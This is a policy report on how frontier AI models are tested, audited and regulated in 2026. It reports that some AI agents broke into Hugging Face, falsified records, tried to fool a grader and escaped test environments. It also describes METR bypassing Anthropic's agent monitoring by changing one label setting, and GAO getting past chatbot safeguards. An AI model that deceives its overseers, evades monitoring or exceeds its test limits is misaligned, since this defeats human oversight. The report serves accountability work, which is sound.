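AISI ran its next major cyber test without internet access. It had spent five months building the test, called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The US security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its defences. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, it had no planted way in. Its designers predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

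On 1 December AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 would give 95% confidence that the true success rate under these conditions is at least 78% (0.05^(1/12)). The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

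Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main conditions that made the task easier than a real attack on a well-defended company. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had automated defences but no security staff to respond to an intrusion, and one set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems sooner than AISI had intended, though without login details. However, the models had no hints or human help, and AISI thinks better tools or a larger budget could improve on the result.

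The NCSC cautioned that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. He told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. A private assessor could have run the same test, but would have found it harder to get a national security agency to help design it and then warn the whole country.

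The result also supports OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for both models, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. GPT-6 Astra had by then been on sale for almost three months, so the published result was a check on OpenAI's judgement but came too late to inform the release decision.

### What the June executive order changed

In the United States, CAISI had been arranging access to models with each developer separately. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that gave the intelligence and security agencies a larger role. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government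 networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". They can also work with officials to select those partners, who get early access to strengthen critical infrastructure. Since the public gets the model later than the partners do, the government may see it well over a month before the public. Earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that Trump had withdrawn a previous version over concerns that it would make American companies less competitive.

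The order does not mention CAISI by name, although the Commerce Department has a consulting role. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model would not become a covered model because it could help make a biological weapon or because it sabotaged its developer's research. Companies met White House officials on 4 August to discuss a framework for assessing models before release, according to VTC News' *AI của Anthropic và OpenAI giả mạo danh tính*, but the White House had no plans to publish the framework it produced.

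### Can the public rely on government testers?

Developers can withdraw the access that this testing depends on. A company that disliked a report could stop supplying models, or supply them too late for a thorough test. But five US developers have signed agreements with CAISI, so a refusal would attract attention, and the government has other ways to apply pressure. Kumari reports that the June directive that made Anthropic switch off two models stayed in force until the end of that month. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the June order as "voluntary in form" but notes how much official machinery it creates. Such pressure may keep developers cooperative, but it is less predictable than a legal right to demand access.

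Officials have good reason to withhold a working method of attack or a test that draws on intelligence, but less reason to withhold a model's name, the date of its test and the broad result. Without those basic facts, customers can't tell whether CAISI found a model safe, found it dangerous or never tested it. A government can release a lot of detail without showing attackers what to do, as AISI did when it published the success rates, costs and main weaknesses of the Zero Energy test.

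Both American programmes also concentrate on national security. That makes sense where officials know things that nobody else does, but it leaves out faults such as the flattery that OpenAI missed in GPT-4o, and how a company's managers treat warnings from staff. AISI's sabotage tests go further, but they still examine models more than the companies that make them.

Capable testers are scarce, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that there are a few hundred worldwide, including those in government. Tests also become outdated quickly. AISI took five months to build its Zero Energy test, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes on its fastest run. Institutes can borrow staff from other agencies and hire firms such as SpecterOps, but they can't reuse a solved test to measure how much better the next model is.

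A government tester doesn't sell AI, but it answers to politicians who may want the industry to grow. Under the Trump administration, the US institute dropped "safety" from its name, and observers expected it to turn towards speeding up AI, Axios reports. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out as its director after four days. The institute still kept testing models and signed up more developers, which is some evidence that it has remained useful. But outsiders would need to see more of its results to judge whether politics has influenced them.

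The June order also concentrates power by letting an intelligence agency decide in secret which models are best at hacking and giving the government early access to them. The NSA has its own reasons to want such a model, since it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. The order calls for rules on how officials may use the models and what they may disclose, but leaves the details to the framework. If those rules stay secret, the public can't check whether they prevent abuse.

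Having several testers reduces this danger. AISI has tested American models too, and anyone can read what it found out about GPT-6 Astra.

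## Laws and pledges on audits, records and inspection

AISI and CAISI can test only the models that developers agree to hand over. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that force developers to disclose some information, and six American companies have made looser promises to the White House. These laws and promises differ in what a developer must record, how long it must keep the records, who may see them, who must test the models and what happens after a breach.

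The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the original text of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which takes effect in stages during 2027 and 2028. The EU's AI Act is older, but the European Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply with the Act.

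| Question | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must the developer record? | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and serious incidents | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and serious incidents | All of these, plus a yearly audit report | Technical documentation, test results and serious incidents | Nothing specific |
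| For how long? | Five years, for text redacted from published documents | Five years, for text redacted from published documents | Five years for redacted text; for the audit report, as long as a model is deployed plus five years | Under the code, ten years after a model goes on the market | No period |
| Who may see it? | The public, with redactions; a state office receives confidential summaries | The public, with redactions; the financial regulator receives confidential summaries | The auditor sees unredacted versions; the public and the state receive redacted ones | The Commission, on demand | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
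| Who must test? | The developer, under its own framework | The developer, under its own framework | The developer; an auditor checks compliance | The developer and, with exceptions, outside evaluators; the Commission may test too | The developer; an outsider assesses its controls |
| What follows a breach? | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall | No penalty |

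### What California and New York require

All three state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of their duties apply to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Computing power is easy to write into a law but is a rough measure of danger. A developer that finds a more efficient way to train could build an equally capable model with fewer operations and fall below the legal threshold. Outsiders can estimate how many operations a training run took, but only the developer knows the exact number. The California Legislature anticipated some of these problems and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027. The department must also consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered.

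A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Normally every three months, the developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risk from using its own models internally. This requirement covers models that are never released to the public, but the summaries are exempt from public-records laws.

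Neither state tells developers which tests to run or what result should stop a release. Both can penalise developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives developers a reason to keep those frameworks vague. A promise to test for biological risks "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to run three named tests before every release. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI in September of failing to publish risk assessments only because the company had made a fairly definite commitment.

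The rules require developers to keep few records. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must keep the text they remove for five years. They have no general duty to keep test transcripts or logs of internal use. The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required large developers to keep, where reasonably possible, enough detail about their tests for others to repeat them. They would have had to keep it for as long as a model was deployed and for five years afterwards, but amendments repealed the article containing this requirement before it took effect.

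Hochul had objected that the original RAISE Act's obligations were broad and not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The changes also brought New York's rules closer to California's, which spares companies from following two different sets. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

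New York kept one advantage over California. A new office in its Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, will oversee the law, and the department can write further rules. These may include extra reporting or publication requirements, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The department could therefore restore some of what the amendments removed without a new vote in the legislature.

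Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

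OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in would probably qualify only under the deception clause. Lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test was "designed to elicit" the falsified records that investigators found, and whether small attempts to fool a grader made a catastrophe materially more likely.

Employees might report what the definition misses. California and Illinois forbid developers to retaliate against staff who work on the risk of such incidents and report a substantial danger or a breach of the law. In California, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues, but not to outside assessors such as METR.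 An employee in the position of Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him over his communication with METR, could therefore not rely on this provision for what he told METR.

### Illinois adds an auditor

DLA Piper (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. California and New York both considered requiring audits but dropped the idea. A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, a date the Assembly committee handling the bill chose to give a young industry time to grow. The first version of New York's RAISE Act also required outside auditors.

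A large developer operating in Illinois must hire an independent third party every year to audit whether it has substantially complied with the section of the law that covers its framework, published reports and statements about risk. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large. The auditor must show competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings.

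The law entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published. This improves on the agreements that METR and Apollo Research had to negotiate. However, the developer may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and may forbid copying or even note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets but leave few working papers for a later inspector.

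The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from the law, assess the company's internal controls, explain the method, name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. A lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If officials ask for the report, the developer may still make the redactions the law permits, so a regulator may know no more than the public.

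An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer complies with its own framework, which is only an indirect check on danger. A developer could pass by writing an undemanding framework and following it faithfully. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, as Gujarat's factories did, and the law doesn't provide for anyone to recheck a sample of the auditor's work. The law also doesn't define "financial interest", so people could dispute whether a sales partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic disqualifies an auditor.

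The penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large and 0.002% for a company earning $50 billion. The audit may cost at least that much, since ten auditors paid $200,000 a year would cost $1 million for six months' work. A developer that skipped the audit would face a fine of up to $3 million for the next violation, though embarrassment may worry it more than the fines. Only the attorney general can sue, and failing to keep redacted text for five years isn't listed among the violations that carry a fine.

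Finding auditors may be the hardest part. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that traditional auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the law requires.

Other bills deal with the auditors themselves. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 proposed that the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would gain some protection if someone sued it for harm. Virginia's HB 797 concerns independent verification organizations, private bodies that a state would license or recognise for such work. California's AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish their details and take reports of misconduct.

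Legal protection would give developers a reason to seek an audit even when none is required. It would also make a lenient certifier more valuable to them, because the certificate could save them far more than the fee. With a register like the one in AB 1405, the state would at least know which auditors' work to inspect.

### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks it finds. The developer must also report serious incidents without undue delay and keep technical documentation that covers its test results.

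Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or other technical means, and this access can include the source code. METR gets comparable access at Anthropic only because the company agreed to it.

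Refusing access or giving misleading answers is itself an offence. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU.

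Under the code of practice, published in July 2025, a developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later in some circumstances. The report explains why the developer considers the risk acceptable and includes random samples of what the model was asked and how it answered in each relevant test. The developer also agrees to keep the underlying documentation for at least ten years after release.

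Signatories also agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each model for systemic risk. Under the code, qualified evaluators have expertise in the subject, the technical skill to test models and adequate information security. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through a full assessment. It can also skip it if it searched early for suitable evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none.

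Both exceptions are reasonable, since repeating every test on a slightly modified model would waste scarce experts' time. But the developer makes the initial judgement in each case, and a few weeks is little time to find specialists in such a small field. A developer that starts its search late, or offers terms that good evaluators refuse, might help bring about its own exemption. The AI Office could challenge this if it looked closely at how the developer searched.

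Not every developer has accepted the code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety chapter and Meta signed none of it. Meta must still obey the Act but can try to show compliance in other ways.

The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the EU AI Act in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set of requests, the office asked leading developers about safety, security, independent external evaluations and how they monitor models already on the market. It sent another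 set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

After the break-ins, the Commission had more questions for AI companies. By mid-September, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it had sent formal requests to several companies about models that escaped their test environments and was building its own secure test environments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) listed the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents among the main developments of November. Such requests can lead to a formal investigation but are still far from a fine or a recall.

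The Commission may have too few staff to make full use of its legal powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists, who can formally alert it to a systemic risk. AISI spent five months building one difficult test, so 36 people will have to choose which models to examine in depth. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an advocacy group, told Soares that regulators should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident.

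The Act covers models that developers use only in house less well, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer preparing a European release has to assess risks during development, but the Commission would have a much weaker basis for inspecting a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company had no plan to release. The American states' quarterly summaries of internal-use risk cover such models more directly, though a summary from the developer is far less of a check than an inspection.

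### The White House accord

The Trump administration has tried to limit state laws of this kind. In December 2025 the president ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI*. The order also put some states' broadband funding at risk. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, argued that companies could not cope with 50 states "running in 50 different directions". That complaint is fair in general but weaker here, because the three frontier laws are nearly identical apart from the Illinois audit. Davis Wright Tremaine thought the laws in New York and California could be prime targets.

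On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The two-page document asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed;
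- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The White House listed xAI in December under its parent company, SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although both accepted the EU's code, which Meta did not accept.

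The layers are sensibly ordered and resemble how banks manage risk. An outside auditor that reports to independent directors has some protection from the managers it criticises. Companies can also start at once, while Illinois's first audits are more than a year away. But the accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord names no common auditor and no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and leaves the companies to develop standards together. It also sets no qualifications for auditors, so a company could hire METR, an accounting firm or a consultancy that sells the company's own products.

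The original text had no dates. On 3 December 2026 the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance, Reuters reports.

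Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The other deadlines are in an awkward order, because companies must hire an auditor a month before they need any minimum standards for the auditor to check. Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to meet the December deadline with assessors they already have. If so, the pledge would change least at the companies that were already the most open.

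The accord suggests that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. Until then, the accord is voluntary, so it can't replace the Illinois audit. SB 315 lets a developer follow equivalent federal rules instead only if those rules require independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

### One hidden test result

One hypothetical case shows how differently these regimes would work. Suppose that in March 2028 a large developer finds that its new model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Its safeguards don't reliably prevent this. Managers leave the result out of every document that anyone else will read, and release the model on 1 April in the United States and Europe.

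In the EU, a developer that had signed the code would have to send the AI Office its model report by 1 April, or a few weeks later at most. Leaving out the result would break the rules, but the AI Office couldn't tell from the report that a test was missing. Outside evaluators would offer the best chance of early discovery. If they ran their own biological tests before release, they might find the same ability without seeing the hidden file, and the developer would have to include their report. If the developer had used one of the code's exceptions, there would be no such report.

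After that, discovery would depend on the Commission deciding to look. It could demand the test records or evaluate the model itself at any time, but it would have no deadline for doing so. It might also receive a tip, since it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Because the code requires developers to keep their documentation for ten years, investigators could still find the result in early 2038, unless someone had destroyed it. The public would learn of it only if the Commission or the developer published it.

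In Illinois, the developer would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by 1 April. The omission would probably make that summary non-compliant, and perhaps misleading, but again nobody outside would notice. The 72-hour rule for incidents wouldn't help, because the result came from a test and nobody was hurt. The quarterly summaries might not include it either, because they cover risks from internal use.

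The auditor would be the first outsider with a right to see the file. If the developer hired one in December 2028 and the audit took three months, the report would arrive at the end of March 2029, a year after the test. The developer would then have 30 days to publish it. A competent auditor would compare the published results with the original test files and find the gap, provided the files still existed and the developer had handed them over. The developer could redact the details from both the public and official copies to protect public safety. It would still have to say what kind of material it had removed and why, so an attentive official would at least know what to ask about.

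Under the accord alone, the company's internal team might find the result while checking its controls, or the external auditor might find it later. Either would tell the board committee, which is supposed to get the problem fixed. That could happen within weeks at a well-run company. But nobody would have to tell the government, customers or the public. The directors themselves might never hear of the result if the auditor's contract didn't cover biological tests, or if managers had also hidden it from the internal team.

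Under all three regimes, an employee could expose the result sooner than any scheduled check. In Illinois, someone who works on these risks could call the attorney general's hotline the day after the test and would be legally protected. The accord adds no protection of its own. Scheduled audits are still worthwhile because they don't require anyone to risk a career. In this example, though, the Illinois audit would come after the model had been on sale for a year.

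### New York City's hiring audits

The duties on frontier developers are too new to show whether companies will obey them. New York City has required something similar since 2023, on a much less technical subject. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021, covers employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias within the year before they use it, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates.

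For the main measure, the auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one. If a tool picks 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75 (30 ÷ 40). The law doesn't set a minimum ratio or require employers to stop using a tool that scores badly. Lawmakers relied on publicity to pressure employers to stop.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, or 4.6% and 3.3% of the employers. The researchers couldn't say how many of the others were breaking the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer with no audit on its website might use no such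 tool, might have decided that its tool didn't count, or might have ignored the law.

*Auditing Work* (2024), by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, helps to explain the silence. They interviewed 16 people who worked with the law, including auditors. Lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and the tools' makers, and people disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. All three problems could recur with frontier AI.

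The city's enforcement was no better. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department responsible. The department had relied largely on complaints and had received only two in two years. Few complaints were to be expected, because applicants rarely know that software has rejected them. When the Comptroller's staff placed test calls to the city's helpline, most went to the wrong place. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

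Illinois has avoided the worst of these mistakes. Its thresholds depend much less on a company's opinion of its own product, and the state will publish a list of registered developers, so journalists and rivals can see who is missing. Illinois also gives auditors a right to the evidence. But it relies on one attorney general to bring every case, and people harmed by a hidden test result would be even less likely than rejected job applicants to know they had reason to complain.

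## What happens after a problem is found

An Illinois auditor who discovered a hidden test result would have to describe it in a report, but could not make the developer fix the model or take it off sale. The private assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI cannot force those changes either.

One fault that METR found shows how much work remains after a discovery. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code. Changing one setting changed the label, which let the agent's activity bypass monitoring entirely.

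After a problem is found, somebody has to tell the developer about it, settle any argument over whether it is real, fix it, test the fix and decide what to publish. If the danger is great enough, somebody also has to stop the model's release or use in the meantime.

| Step | Who holds the power today | What others can do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Whoever finds the fault, within the terms of any contract | Employees can report faults to managers or officials |
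| Dispute | Nobody neutral; the assessor and the developer argue it out | Transluce can appeal to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Fix | The developer | A court can order changes if a state wins a lawsuit |
| Re-test | The developer, which decides whether to supply the corrected version | The European Commission can demand access; anyone can test a public model |
| Publication | The assessor or the developer, depending on the contract | State testing institutes choose what to publish from their own tests |
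| Delay or stop | The developer's leadership | The European Commission can restrict or recall a model; the US government has suspended access by directive |

### From notice to re-test

Reporting a problem to a developer is easier for an assessor who works in its office than for an outsider. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* pointed out that software security had developed reporting channels, legal protection and rewards for people who find faults, while general-purpose AI had not. Some AI developers now pay bounties, but a researcher who finds a flaw shared by several companies' models may still have to report it to each company separately.

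Businesses that build on a faulty model need to know about the fault too. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes giving the full findings to the developer and to the body that oversees the assessors. Businesses using the model would learn how it performs in their own settings, but would not receive the developer's trade secrets.

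The developer may then dispute the finding. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for the US Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators got past the safeguards of all four and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. Two platforms helped plan an attack with explosives, and two helped plan an attack on the electrical grid.

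Anthropic replied that the tests captured one point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between platforms, and GAO agreed. OpenAI asked where the details in the plans had come from, which was a reasonable question because the investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience. GAO referred the company to its methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had provided information an attacker could use. These exchanges narrowed the report's conclusions but did not remove them, and GAO kept control of the report throughout.

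GAO withheld its prompts and methods and did not name individual platforms in its detailed findings. That keeps the methods from attackers but also prevents other testers from checking whether the companies have fixed the weaknesses.

A re-test should begin by repeating the original attack enough times to estimate how often it still works. Suppose an attack worked half the time before a fix and then fails ten times in a row. The fix has almost certainly helped, since the chance of ten failures at the old rate is 0.1% (0.5^10). But the attack could still work up to 26% of the time, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 failures in a row, and an attacker with an automated tool could still exploit a 1% success rate.

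The tester also has to try variations, because a filter may catch the reported prompt but miss a paraphrase. It is also useful to vary who seems to be asking. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce did this while keeping the tasks the same. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI lab. A re-test by someone who seems to work for a lab could therefore make a fix look slightly better than it is.

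A fix can introduce new faults, so developers need to repeat at least some of the tests that earlier came back clean. Patricia Paskov of AVERI told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that evaluations can inform a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before a developer decides whether to release a model. Outsiders often have no right to take part in the retesting. METR's work in March was a single engagement with a follow-up only tentatively planned, but METR now has a permanent team at Anthropic that is well placed to check the company's fixes.

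### Who can stop a release

When a problem is found before a release, the developer's leadership normally decides what to do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that developers' safety frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes leave unclear who has the authority to decide. Staff could agree that a finding is serious without knowing who has to act on it. Developers can also change their own standards, and the institute, an advocacy group, accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The institute's graders relied on public data and what the companies told them, so some internal rules may be clearer than the published ones.

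Outside assessors have no veto. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says they can confirm safety claims, add an independent method and supplement the company's expertise. The closest they come to a veto is an appeal to the company's directors. OpenAI said in 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee, to which Transluce can appeal, could delay a launch until safety concerns were resolved. That power is useful only if the directors are willing to overrule the executives they work with.

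The US government has shown that it can stop a model quickly. It had blocked foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos by 12 June 2026 and lifted the ban on 30 June, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. Because the directive was vague, outsiders couldn't tell what the company had to fix, or whether it had fixed anything by the time the ban ended. Officials who stop a model need to give a reason and set a test for lifting the order, or they may punish a developer without making anyone safer.

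The European Commission has a clearer legal basis for restricting or recalling a model, but it had not used this power by early December. A recall would do little about a model whose weights the developer has published, because users would keep their copies.

Most of these powers apply to models that are already available to outsiders or soon will be. A ban on release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, for example, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. Only someone inside OpenAI could have stopped the test in time.

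### What developers did about 179 serious findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, Belfer Center, 2026) examines how often developers act on what outsiders find. It draws on 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

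The researchers classified 211 of the findings, or 19%, as adverse, meaning that each was an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer and pointed to a credible safety hazard. They judged hazards by the developers' own published safety frameworks, which makes it harder for a company to dismiss a finding as irrelevant.

The researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response to each of the 179 findings that met preset criteria for significant risk. A response had to be a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to have documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it. The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%).

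Governments did little more. The researchers documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

Developers may have acted on some of the 86% of serious warnings that the study counted as having no response. A company that fixed a jailbreak and then announced "improved robustness" in its next system card, without crediting anyone, would count as not having responded. So would a company that kept quiet about a repair because describing it would help attackers. Developers also had at most three months to respond to findings from August 2026 before the study appeared.

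The sample also leaves out much of the work where developers cooperate most closely with outsiders. Many of CAISI's evaluations have never been published, and developers can fix faults that such testers report privately before anyone else sees the model. The study doesn't count those fixes because it covers only published reports.

However, the 25 documented responses may overstate what developers achieved, because the definition doesn't require evidence that the mitigation worked. Casper also has a known position in this debate, having co-written Brundage and colleagues' proposal for audits and Charnock and colleagues' case for embedded assessors.

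If developers had silently fixed 100 of the 154 findings, the share left without any remedy would be 30% (54 of 179), compared with 86% if they had fixed none. Nobody outside the companies can say which figure is closer, so a hospital or bank has to choose a model without knowing. Casper and colleagues conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways that others can attribute and verify, and their evidence supports this.

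There is even less public record of what developers find in their own checks. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 75 public system cards and traced 519 evaluations to the people who ran them. Developers ran 68% of these themselves, and they choose which of their own results to cite. Chinese developers publish far less. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found safety results for only 31, with just nine available by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have tested the other models privately, but in that case any faults they found, and any repairs they made, are also private.

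Developers could remove much of this doubt without revealing how an attack works. For each serious finding, a company could publish the date it was notified, whether it accepts the finding, whether it has fixed the problem, and who re-tested it. Charnock and colleagues similarly want developers to publish a follow-up report saying which recommendations they will adopt, and then report their progress.

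### How other industries follow up

Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluation organisations with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that AI companies could respond more consistently under formal mechanisms, inspired by those industries, for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. Existing American rules show how such mechanisms work.

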